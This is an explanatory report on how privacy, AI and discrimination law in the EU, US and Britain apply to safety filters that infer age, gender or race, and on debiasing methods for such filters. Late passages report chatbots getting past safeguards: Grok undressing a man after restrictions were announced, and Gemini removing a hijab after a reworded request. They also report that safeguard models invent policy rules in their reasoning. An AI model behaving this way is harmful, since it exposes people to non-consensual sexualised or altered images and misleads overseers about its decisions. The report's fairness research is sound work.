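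The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, has separate rules for biometric data. These are personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a picture of a face. Google's adults-only setting for pictures generated from text doesn't normally involve biometric data, because the faces don't belong to real people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also exclude data about dead people. Age checks on two photographs of children from 1950 could therefore fall under different rules if one of the children has since died and the other is still alive.

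The law on child abuse images can apply even when the child is invented. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. One of its new bans covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. The ban relies on a 2011 definition that includes sexual pictures of anyone who appears to be a child. A filter's guess about an invented person's age can therefore matter a great deal, even though privacy law doesn't cover that guess. Another new ban covers intimate pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented, so it doesn't apply to pictures of invented adults.

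### Special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. It does not include age or gender.

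A photograph isn't automatically special category data, even if it clearly shows someone's skin colour. According to a GDPR recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, a photograph counts as biometric data only if a company processes it with technology that can identify or authenticate the person. A filter that estimates age without identifying the person doesn't meet that condition. But data revealing racial origin is a separate special category, and the recital doesn't settle whether a photograph falls into it.

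The EU Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put people's declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can indicate someone's sexual orientation, and the Court held that this indirect information was enough for Article 9 to apply. Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta's collection of data about Facebook users' visits to other websites. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data allow someone to work out a listed characteristic, regardless of whether the conclusion is correct or the company wanted to know.

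A wrong guess about someone's race is therefore as sensitive in law as a correct one. The 2023 ruling also covers information about people other than the user. For example, the message "My neighbour is gay and teaches chemistry" could be special category data about the neighbour, if the context identifies them.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Read literally, it would cover almost every photograph of a face and any text in a dialect associated with an ethnic group. In 2020, before either judgment, Europe's data protection authorities took a narrower view, saying that video surveillance footage isn't always special category data, but that Article 9 applies if the operator uses it to deduce a listed characteristic. On that view, Article 9 would cover a filter that outputs a race, but not a nudity filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", even if skin colour affects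 its score.

A company that infers race needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. One is explicit consent, which is hard to obtain for uploads because the person who uploads a group photograph can't consent for the other adults in it. Another covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only if EU or national law provides for it.

For age and gender, a company needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. It still can't collect data it doesn't need. In January 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-394/23 that a French rail company didn't need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets, and could address them politely without making them choose. A platform whose nudity rule depends on gender has a better reason to infer it, but would still have to explain why it couldn't enforce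 an acceptable rule with less data.

### Biometric categorisation under the AI Act

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories, which can include age, sex and ethnicity, based on their biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a US privacy think tank, notes that categories based on clothing or accessories don't count. A filter that classifies an identifiable person as a woman from a bare torso is therefore doing biometric categorisation, while one that only detects a bra is not.

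Text filters are mostly outside these rules. The Commission's draft guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric data but not the content or style of what someone types. Guessing race from a surname or dialect is therefore not biometric categorisation, although the GDPR still applies to it.

Article 5(1)(g) of the Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. The Commission published guidelines on this ban in February 2025. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a system that claims to deduce someone's race from their voice. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators use them, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur bases its own overview, *Prohibited practices*, on them. A company that breaks the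 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's introduction to the bans.

The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, this exception isn't only for the police and is meant to allow work that prevents bias or makes data more representative. The ban also applies only to systems that categorise individuals, not to analyses that describe only a whole group. Under the guidelines, sorting people by skin or eye colour doesn't count as inferring their race.

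The distinction between skin colour and race is hard to maintain, because a developer could call its categories "darker skin" and "lighter skin" and get nearly the same results as with "Black" and "white". The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear how the ban would apply to systems that do not explicitly infer a sensitive trait but make similar outcomes possible. It also sees an unresolved conflict between the GDPR, which allows some sensitive inferences with explicit consent, and the AI Act, which bans them even with consent.

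Article 3(40) excludes a categorisation feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission's examples include tools that let shoppers preview a product on their own face and filters that let social media users alter their pictures. It is less clear whether the exception covers a safety filter. Sora's under-18 classifier was part of its upload process, which supports applying the exception. But Sora could have animated photographs without checking anyone's age. The reason for the check was therefore safety, and it is debatable whether that counts as a technical reason. Hive would have a weaker claim to the exception because it sells its classifier as a separate product.

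Annex III of the Act classes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document and test the system, and make human oversight possible. The Commission's draft guidelines limit these attributes to the characteristics in Article 9 of the GDPR, which don't include sex or age, although EU discrimination law protects people on both grounds. One of the Act's recitals supports this limit. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes from the draft that assigning an age or gender to a customer, including for an age check, isn't high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* treats categorisation by ethnic origin as high-risk.

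A company with an age or gender classifier may still have to tell people about it. Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, except when the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime. Informing a user who submits a selfie is easy, but informing a stranger in an uploaded photograph is much harder. The Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on July 20, 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

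### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) points out that it didn't suspend the bans already in force.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race and other sensitive traits from biometric data | February 2, 2025 |
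| Wider permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias | July 27, 2026 |
| Duty to tell people about biometric categorisation | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on generating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk biometric categorisation | December 2, 2027 |

The wider permission, in Article 4a, matters most for testing filters. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special category data for this purpose. A company that wanted to know whether its nudity filter blocked more pictures of Black people had no clear basis for recording the race of the people pictured, because the filter probably wasn't high-risk. Article 4a now extends the permission to providers and users of any AI system or model, if bias could harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

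The conditions are strict. The company must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough
- limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes
- restrict access to authorised people and document it
- keep the data from other parties
- delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends
- record why it needed them.

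In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked that companies use such data only where strictly necessary (National Law Review (2026)), and the final text includes those words. The text doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

Some of these conditions make good auditing harder. Companies must keep the data from other parties, so they can't easily give race labels to an outside auditor. Meta's US survey divided encrypted answers among several institutions, and it's unclear whether a European version would count as sharing the data. The deletion rule is also a problem for a company that retrains its filter every few months, because it needs the same test set again to check that the gap hasn't returned. Tech Policy Press suggests a secure test collection to which developers submit their models. This would avoid the sharing problem if the organisation that holds the collection may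 lawfully keep it.

The ban on non-consensual intimate images gives companies a new reason to filter. It covers generators made to produce such images, as well as those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the EU regulation lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. The recital also lists "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae" as intimate parts but doesn't mention male ones, the same distinction as in Hive's labels.

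The ban covers realistic pictures of identifiable people made without their consent, and the recital excludes medical uses with consent and partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. The ban therefore doesn't justify blocking every picture of a bare-chested woman. A company that fears the fine may still set its filter's threshold low, because blocking harmless pictures doesn't breach the ban.

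### The United States

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written permission before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent or $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. Photographs and demographic data don't count as biometric identifiers, so the law doesn't cover a label such as "woman, 30", but it might cover the face scan that produced the label.

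Courts have disagreed about whether the scan must be able to identify the person. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western United States ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that it must, after some trial judges had let cases proceed without that requirement. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Martell v. X*, a suit over the social network's software for detecting nude images, because the man who sued hadn't shown that the software scanned his face geometry or could identify him. Under this interpretation, a filter that estimates age or gender and then discards its measurements is fairly safe from such suits.

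Other state laws restrict sensitive inferences directly. Colorado requires consent to infer racial or ethnic origin, except for people over 13 when the purpose would be obvious to them and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours. Maryland lets companies process data that reveal race only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. Its list of sensitive data also includes being transgender or non-binary, which the GDPR's list doesn't mention. California lets people limit some uses of data that reveal race, but not if the company processes the data without intending to infer characteristics. That exception would probably cover a nudity filter with no race label.

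Discrimination suits have been less successful. The best-known one about race and automated moderation is *Newman v. Google*. In June 2020, African American and Hispanic video makers sued YouTube and Google, claiming that YouTube's software restricted their videos while allowing similar ones by white users. Most of their examples concerned Restricted Mode, a setting that schools, for instance, can use to hide videos the software has tagged as unsuitable for some audiences.

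The video makers' constitutional claims failed because YouTube is a private company and the First Amendment restricts only the government, as the digital rights group EFF explains in connection with an earlier suit against YouTube. Section 1981, a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, requires intent, which the video makers hadn't adequately alleged. In the 2021 ruling, quoted in Goldman's *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation*, the court counted it against them that many of their videos were still available and able to earn advertising revenue. That is a reasonable test for deliberate exclusion but a poor one for a biased classifier, which might restrict 10% of one group's videos and 5% of another's while leaving most of both groups' videos available.

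By 2023, the case depended mainly on a contract. In late 2021, YouTube had added a statement to its guidelines that it applied them "to everyone equally", whatever the creator's background. The judge accepted this as an enforceable promise in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023), but he dismissed the case for good because the video makers hadn't given enough evidence that YouTube had broken the promise.

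The plaintiffs had compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones by users they described as white, but 26 of the 58 came from large corporations. Some pairs had little in common. For example, one plaintiff's make-up tutorial joked about the Ku Klux Klan, and the tutorials it was compared with did not. A few pairs, such as boxing videos with similar commentary, differed in no obvious way except race, but YouTube had restricted the plaintiffs' videos before it made the promise. The judge considered it plausible in general that such software could discriminate by race. To show that it had, the plaintiffs would have needed the restriction rates for comparable videos by each racial group, which YouTube was in a much better position to calculate.

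The law professor Eric Goldman is sceptical of the whole series of suits. In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, he notes that the same law firm also represented conservative and LGBTQ video makers, and objects that YouTube can't discriminate against everyone. But the suits' claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a filter could wrongly restrict all of these groups more often than it restricts other users.

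### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's list of special categories when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on inferring race. The more important law is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination by businesses that serve the public. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age, including one they are wrongly thought to have. A company can justify direct discrimination by age but generally not by race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

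Lawyers disagree about whether a learned proxy discriminates directly or indirectly. If a nudity filter without gender labels blocks more harmless pictures of women, this looks like indirect discrimination. The company could then defend the filter by showing that it needed the filter and had no less harmful alternative. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased software discriminates directly, even if nobody intended it. If a court applied this argument to the nudity filter, the company would lose that defence.

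Public bodies also have to consider equality before they use such software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not done enough to find out whether its face recognition was biased by race or sex. Private companies have no such duty, but the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to process data on racial origin to check whether they treat people equally. They can't use that permission to make decisions about a particular person.

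### What a blocked person can demand

In the EU, the strongest rights come from the Digital Services Act. A hosting service that removes or hides a user's content must explain why, including the facts behind the decision, the rule the content broke and whether the service used automation. Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept free complaints for at least six months and can't let software alone decide them. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding.

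If a social network removes a woman's holiday photograph, she can therefore ask for a person to review the decision. The Act doesn't explicitly require the platform to tell her that the software classified her as female or under 18, but she could argue that this guess is one of the facts behind the decision. Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate, but they don't have to break these down by gender or race.

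It's much less certain that these rights apply when an image generator refuses to make a postcard. The Act was designed for services that store or spread what users provide, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to chatbots and generators. It's hard to say whether it covers a private request that a filter blocks before any output appears. A video that a user shared on Sora's public feed was much closer to an ordinary post.

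Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person contest the decision and obtain human review. One blocked picture is unlikely to be significant enough, but someone whose account was closed or who was falsely reported to the police would have a much stronger claim.

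X secretly reduced the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after its software wrongly associated a post about the EU's planned child abuse law with child sexual exploitation. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the restriction significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work. By that reasoning, an adult who relies on ChatGPT for work might be able to challenge being placed in the teenage version, but OpenAI could reply that the adult can still use most of the service.

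The user and the person in the photograph have different rights. If a filter wrongly takes a 24-year-old for a child and blocks her friend from uploading a photo of her, the friend can complain under the Digital Services Act. The 24-year-old can ask under the GDPR what data the company holds about her and have a wrong age corrected. Those rights are of little use if the filter discarded the estimate a second later.

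British law now permits most automated decisions with significant effects if people can contest them, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use special category data. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that must protect children from harmful content must also accept complaints from users whose age they misjudged. US law gives people no general right to an explanation or an appeal, so users there mostly depend on what the company offers.

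### The rules applied to four filters

| Filter | GDPR special category data | EU AI Act | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18 check on uploads | No | Allowed, possibly with a duty to inform people | Allowed, with some risk under Illinois law if it scans faces | Allowed if proportionate |
| Gendered nudity label | Usually not | Allowed, possibly with a duty to inform people | Allowed, with some risk under Illinois law if it scans faces | Unsettled |
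| Race-specific threshold | Yes | Probably banned | Risk of a claim for intentional discrimination | Probably illegal |
| Race tags used only for an audit | Yes | Allowed under strict conditions | Allowed, but some states restrict sensitive data | Allowed for equality monitoring |

The under-18 check is the easiest to defend. In Britain, adults who look young could complain that a filter treated them worse because of their apparent age, but protecting children is a strong justification. The company would have to show that the check is proportionate, so the check's false positive rate and any appeal process could become evidence. In Illinois, it matters how the classifier works, because a model that uses the whole picture, including a school uniform or a child's height, might never scan anyone's face geometry.

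The gendered nudity label is more of a problem under discrimination law than under privacy law. A platform that removes a woman's bare-chested photograph but allows a man's treats her worse, and in Britain advertisers' preferences alone can't justify direct sex discrimination. The platform might argue that the two cases aren't comparable because society regards women's breasts differently, but that argument is hard to assess without a ruling on such a filter. EU law on sex discrimination in services excludes media content, and it's unclear whether that exclusion covers a social network's nudity rule.

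In 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. Nudity software classifies bodies by appearance, so it may label a transgender woman female although the Act treats her as male. She could still bring a discrimination claim based on the sex the software assigned her, or on the Act's separate protection for people who change gender.

A race-specific threshold faces the most serious legal obstacles. The filter would infer each person's race from a picture and use it to decide how to treat the upload, which is very close to the wording of the EU ban. A company could argue that it falls under the exception for filtering lawfully held images. The guidelines give this some support, since one of their examples is police sorting material they suspect of containing CSAM. But the exception seems to be meant for organising datasets rather than for deciding what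 happens to each new upload.

The company could also argue that Article 4a allows it to process race data for bias "correction", and that a lower threshold corrects a bias against Black children. This argument works best if the threshold is used only until the developer retrains the classifier. But Article 4a is an exception to the rules on special category data and doesn't lift the ban on inferring race. Setting thresholds by skin tone would help the company more, because the guidelines don't treat skin tone as race, although the GDPR and the duties for high-risk systems might still apply.

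In the United States, a race-specific threshold would supply the intent that was missing in *Newman*, because the company would have chosen to treat people differently by race. A Black parent whose holiday photograph it flagged could point to that choice. If the company had also made a promise like YouTube's, the threshold might break it. In its defence, the company could say that the threshold depends on the race of the child in the picture, not the user's, and that its purpose is to protect Black children equally. British law allows proportionate "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, but that defence is weaker if Black families bear most of the false alarms.

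Race tags for an audit are legally much safer, because nobody's upload depends on them. In the EU, the rules depend on how the pictures are tagged. If people label them, there is no AI system to ban, although the GDPR still covers the labels. If a face classifier assigns a race to each picture, the company needs both the exception for labelling datasets and the permission in Article 4a. It would lose that protection if it later copied the tags into the live filter to choose a threshold.

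## Filters that avoid inferring demographics

To build a safety filter that never outputs anyone's gender or race, developers can change the rule, drop the labels, balance the training data, try to erase gender from the model, give extra weight to the filter's mistakes, or have a language model apply a written policy. Some of these methods make blocking less unequal, but none guarantees equal treatment, because a filter can react to hair, clothing or dialect even if it never labels anyone's group. Age is the hardest attribute to do without because some rules exist only to protect children. Applying those rules to everyone could block more than two thousand pictures of adults for each additional child protected.

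### Rules that need no attribute

A nudity rule that treats all bare chests alike can be applied without guessing anyone's gender, which is why the Oversight Board asked Meta for criteria of this kind. The platform still has to decide whether to allow all bare chests or block them all. The table shows a made-up example with 600 pictures of bare-chested men, 100 of bare-chested women, and a gender classifier that mislabels 3% of each group.

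| Rule | Men's pictures blocked | Women's pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block women's chests only | 18 | 97 |
| Block every bare chest | 600 | 100 |
| Allow every bare chest | 0 | 0 |

A filter that treats every bare chest the same way, whether it blocks or allows them, avoids mistakes about gender. Blocking them all would remove another 582 pictures of men that nobody objected to. Allowing them all would leave up pictures that some advertisers and users dislike. The platform would also need a separate rule for pictures posted without consent, because a filter can't detect that from a photograph.

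Some laws make a fully neutral rule harder to write. Australia's Online Safety Act (Australian Government, 2021) protects people against intimate images that others post without their consent. Its definition of these images covers anyone's genital area, but it covers breasts only if the person is female, transgender or intersex. While the law was still a bill, the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab asked lawmakers to simplify and clarify how this applied to transgender and intersex people who don't identify as female. A platform can avoid deciding whom the breast rule covers by protecting everyone's chest in pictures taken in private, since the definition doesn't stop it from being stricter than the law.

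A rule with neutral wording can still be enforced unequally, though. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the social network X then announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people. The announcement made no exception for men. Within weeks, a male reporter from The Verge uploaded pictures of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), Grok complied and also put him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual poses.

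One explanation is that xAI had tuned its safeguards on pictures of women, because most of the complaints concerned women. Another is that the safeguards didn't cover every version of Grok. Reuters describes the changes as a block on sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, plus further restrictions in places where such images are illegal. The Verge's reporter had used the Grok app, the website and the chatbot interface on X. The rule failed to protect him, but his test can't show that a woman would have fared better. Reuters had six men and three women test Grok after the change. That is a better design, but nine people are too few to measure a difference between the sexes.

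### Dropping the labels

A company can also stop its software from returning a gender. In February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" in Cloud Vision, its image-analysis service for developers, with labels such as "person". Google told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". Google's current image filters have no gender category either.

Microsoft announced a broader withdrawal in June 2022. Its face-analysis service would stop offering estimates of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up for general use. Microsoft said one reason was that customers could use these estimates to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access on June 21, and existing customers had another year. Microsoft has since clarified in *What is the Azure Face service?* that gender and emotion estimates are retired, but customers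 with a "responsible use case" can request age estimates.

Another Microsoft product, which writes captions for pictures, still refers to people's gender. Microsoft says the captions use "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" by default, and that developers can choose "person" instead. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user called mm complained that this option didn't change the pronouns and produced captions such as "a person with her eyes closed". The software had still inferred a gender, and the option removed it only from the noun.

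Removing gender labels stops customers from building gendered rules on them and avoids giving non-binary people a label that can't be right. But it doesn't change how a nudity filter scores a picture. Although LAION's classifier had no gender label, it flagged pictures of women far more often than pictures of men in Leu and colleagues' audit. A company that drops gender labels everywhere also loses an easy way to notice such a gap.

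### Training on matched examples

A developer has to change the training to change the scores. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI added artificial sentences to its text filter's training data because earlier versions had classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, even on their own. The filter could also flag "all immigrants". Of the 21 training examples with this phrase, 17 were hateful, so the filter may have learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate.

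The researchers looked for other such phrases by deleting words from training examples until the filter's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the filter was usually reacting to the right words. A developer could use the same method to find which words caused a harmless message to be blocked.

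The 69,000 artificial sentences raised the filter's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, and another 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's real traffic raised it to 0.843. Neither gain shows whether the filter became less biased. Markov and colleagues say that the word "gay" could still raise a message's hate score and "her" its sexual score, and that they could not fully eliminate this bias.

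The choice of sentences may be part of the reason. If a filter learns that "Latinos are selfish" is hateful and "black blankets are selfish" is safe, it learns that an insult needs a human target. It doesn't learn to give "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight" the same score. For that, a developer can pair each sentence with a version that names a different group, and penalise the filter for any difference:

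training error = ordinary error + λ × |score of the sentence − score of the swapped sentence|

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much equal scores matter compared with correct ones. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), Sahaj Garg and colleagues used this kind of penalty to train filters for toxic comments.

The method is based on counterfactual fairness, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines as giving a person the same result they would have got if their demographic information had been different. Checking this normally requires that information, so according to the survey, such measures don't work directly when it is incomplete. Sentences that name a group are easier to test, because the developer can swap the word without knowing anything about the writer. Dialect is harder, since there is no single word to swap.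 Some swaps also change the meaning. "That's so gay" can be an insult, while "that's so straight" usually isn't, so a filter that has to score them alike will get one wrong.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tests models that find a person or object in a picture from a written description. It uses matched pictures in the same way, both to measure the models' social bias and to train them out of it. These models aren't safety filters, but developers could train a nudity filter on similar pairs, such as a photograph of a man on a beach and an edited version with a woman's face.

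A filter can pass that test and still block women more often. Suppose it reacts only to long hair, and blocks 10% of harmless pictures of people with long hair and 2% of all others. If 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair (all these numbers are invented), it blocks 8.4% of harmless pictures of women and 2.8% of those of men. Editing the face but not the hair doesn't affect the score, so the filter seems fair. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) found the same problem in real image classifiers, and attributes it to features such as hair length, which are correlated with gender but wouldn't be altered by a change of gender itself.

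### Erasing gender from the model

Instead of balancing the examples, a developer can try to make gender unreadable inside the filter. A common method trains a second network that guesses gender from the filter's internal numbers, and rewards the filter when the guess fails:

filter's training error = error in detecting nudity − λ × error in guessing gender

If this works perfectly, the filter detects nudity while the second network guesses gender no better than chance. The second network has to be trained on pictures labelled by gender, so making a filter that doesn't infer gender still depends on someone labelling people's gender beforehand.

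How well this can work depends on how many signs of gender a picture contains. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid different parts of the photographs in COCO, one of the collections in Leu and colleagues' audit, and trained a new gender classifier on each version. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which is how often it would rank a woman's picture as more female than a man's. Random guessing would score 50%.

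| What the classifier could see | Right picture ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline cut out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The picture's average colour | 58.0% |

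Even the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture were a slight clue to the person's gender. The researchers think this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were lighter-skinned and photographed close up. On average, the women also filled 18% of the picture, compared with 13% for the men. Ties and skateboards were clues that the person was a man, and handbags and hair dryers that the person was a woman.

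Colour alone is too weak a clue to explain much unequal blocking. The result for covered people matters more, because it shows that blacking out everyone in a picture can still leave plenty of information about their gender. But the experiment shows only what a classifier can learn when its task is to guess gender, and Meister and colleagues note that a cue in the data needn't affect another task or harm anyone.

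Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that trains a network to remove signs of gender from the picture itself. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were background and the rest belonged to people. On average, the method removed about a fifth of the background. In a nudity filter, it could remove the beach or hospital bed that shows why someone is undressed. For this reason, they advise developers to measure results for each gender and correct the differences, instead of trying to make the software blind to gender.

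Text has the same problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained networks to convert tweets into numbers that hid the writers' race, gender and age from an opposing network trained to predict them. The opposing network seemed to fail, as intended, but a new classifier trained on the supposedly cleaned numbers still predicted these attributes better than chance. To find out whether the erasure worked, a developer therefore has to test it with a fresh classifier.

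### Helping the worst-served group without labels

Some training methods leave gender and dialect in the data and try to reduce the mistakes they cause. These methods assume that the examples a model gets most wrong are more likely to come from a disadvantaged group, as *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) explains. Giving those examples more weight should then help the group, even if nobody knows which group it is.

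*Just Train Twice* (2021) first trains an ordinary model for a short time and notes which training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a new model, counting those examples several times.

As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmless posts are in a dialect, and that the first model wrongly flags 20 of these and 19 of the other 950. If each mistake counts 20 times in the second round, the dialect's share of the training data rises from 5% to about 25%:

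(30 + 20 × 20) ÷ (961 + 39 × 20) = 430 ÷ 1,741

One test in *Just Train Twice* used toxic and harmless online comments that mention groups such as women, Muslims or gay people. Ordinary training correctly classified 92.6% of all comments but only 57.4% of those in the worst-served group. Training twice raised accuracy for the worst-served group to 69.3% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.1%. A method that used group labels throughout training reached 69.9% for the worst-served group, so a developer can get most of the benefit without labelling the whole training set. The researchers still needed a smaller set of comments with group labels to choose settings, such as how many times to count each mistake.

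The method relies on correct labels, which is a serious weakness for hate filters. Sap and colleagues found that annotators had labelled many tweets in African American English as offensive when they weren't. If the first model correctly passes such a tweet, the method treats this as a mistake and counts the wrong label 20 times, so the new model would learn the annotators' prejudice more thoroughly than the first did.

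Deliberate attacks cause a similar problem. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), which introduced an early version of this approach, warns that examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. People try to get around safety filters every day, so any system that learns from its users' messages is exposed to this problem. The paper also says its method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the method can't enforce fairness as a strict requirement.

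A variant called adversarial reweighting uses a second model to look for patterns in the mistakes, and gives more weight to examples that fit a pattern. Random labelling errors should then matter less, because they don't form a pattern. But if the second model finds that many of the mistakes contain "I'ma" or "she be working", it has in effect identified a group of people by their dialect, even though nobody labelled the group.

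### Written policies for reasoning models

All of these methods require training. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models that take a written policy and a message and reason about whether the message breaks the policy. A company can change its rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. It could write a policy about conduct, such as "block threats of violence against anyone", and tell the model to ignore the writer's dialect and identity.

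OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies to each message at once, and an answer counted only if it was right for every policy. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger model. OpenAI adds that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

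The report's only bias test was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions don't include enough information to tell who did something, so the right answer is that nobody can know. The larger model got 93% of these right, up from 87% for the model it was based on. This shows that it usually avoids stereotypes when it answers questions. A company choosing a filter needs to know how often the model flags harmless messages about gay people or in African American English, which BBQ doesn't measure. The company can find out with the same kind of swap test that Hartmann and colleagues ran on older services.

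The models are also too slow to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI, which has a similar model, uses smaller classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should assess. This can preserve a smaller classifier's bias. Suppose the classifier sends on 20% of harmless posts in a dialect and 5% of other harmless posts, and the reasoning model wrongly blocks a tenth of what it receives (again, invented numbers). Then 2% of the harmless dialect posts are blocked, compared with 0.5% of the others. That is far fewer than if the classifier had blocked posts directly, but harmless posts in the dialect are still blocked four times as often. The reasoning model also can't catch abuse that the classifier never sends it.

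OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can contain made-up content, including rules that aren't in the policy. Comparing their decisions on matched messages is therefore a more reliable way to detect bias than reading their reasoning. The models read only text, so they can't replace a nudity filter or an age classifier for photographs.

### Whether a filter that infers nothing treats people equally

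A filter may discriminate against women or Muslims even if it doesn't know who they are. The nudity audits are evidence of this, although the filters in those audits may have learned proxies for demographics. An October 2026 test of religious clothing suggests that even a filter free of proxies can be unfair, because a rule that never mentions a group can still protect some people less than others.

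Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026) describes a Guardian test of whether chatbots would remove a woman's hijab in an AI-generated picture. The Guardian ran the test after a far-right French politician posted a picture of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab. Gemini refused at first, but removed it when asked to make the woman look more "western". Claude can't edit images, and answered that it wouldn't make such an edit if it could.

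ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, although Grok offered to change it to underwear. ChatGPT replied that removing a dress "would expose the person's body", while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. The pattern fits a rule about exposed skin, although a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal isn't good evidence of how its filters work. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, so at least in these few requests it was equally permissive with clothing from three religions.

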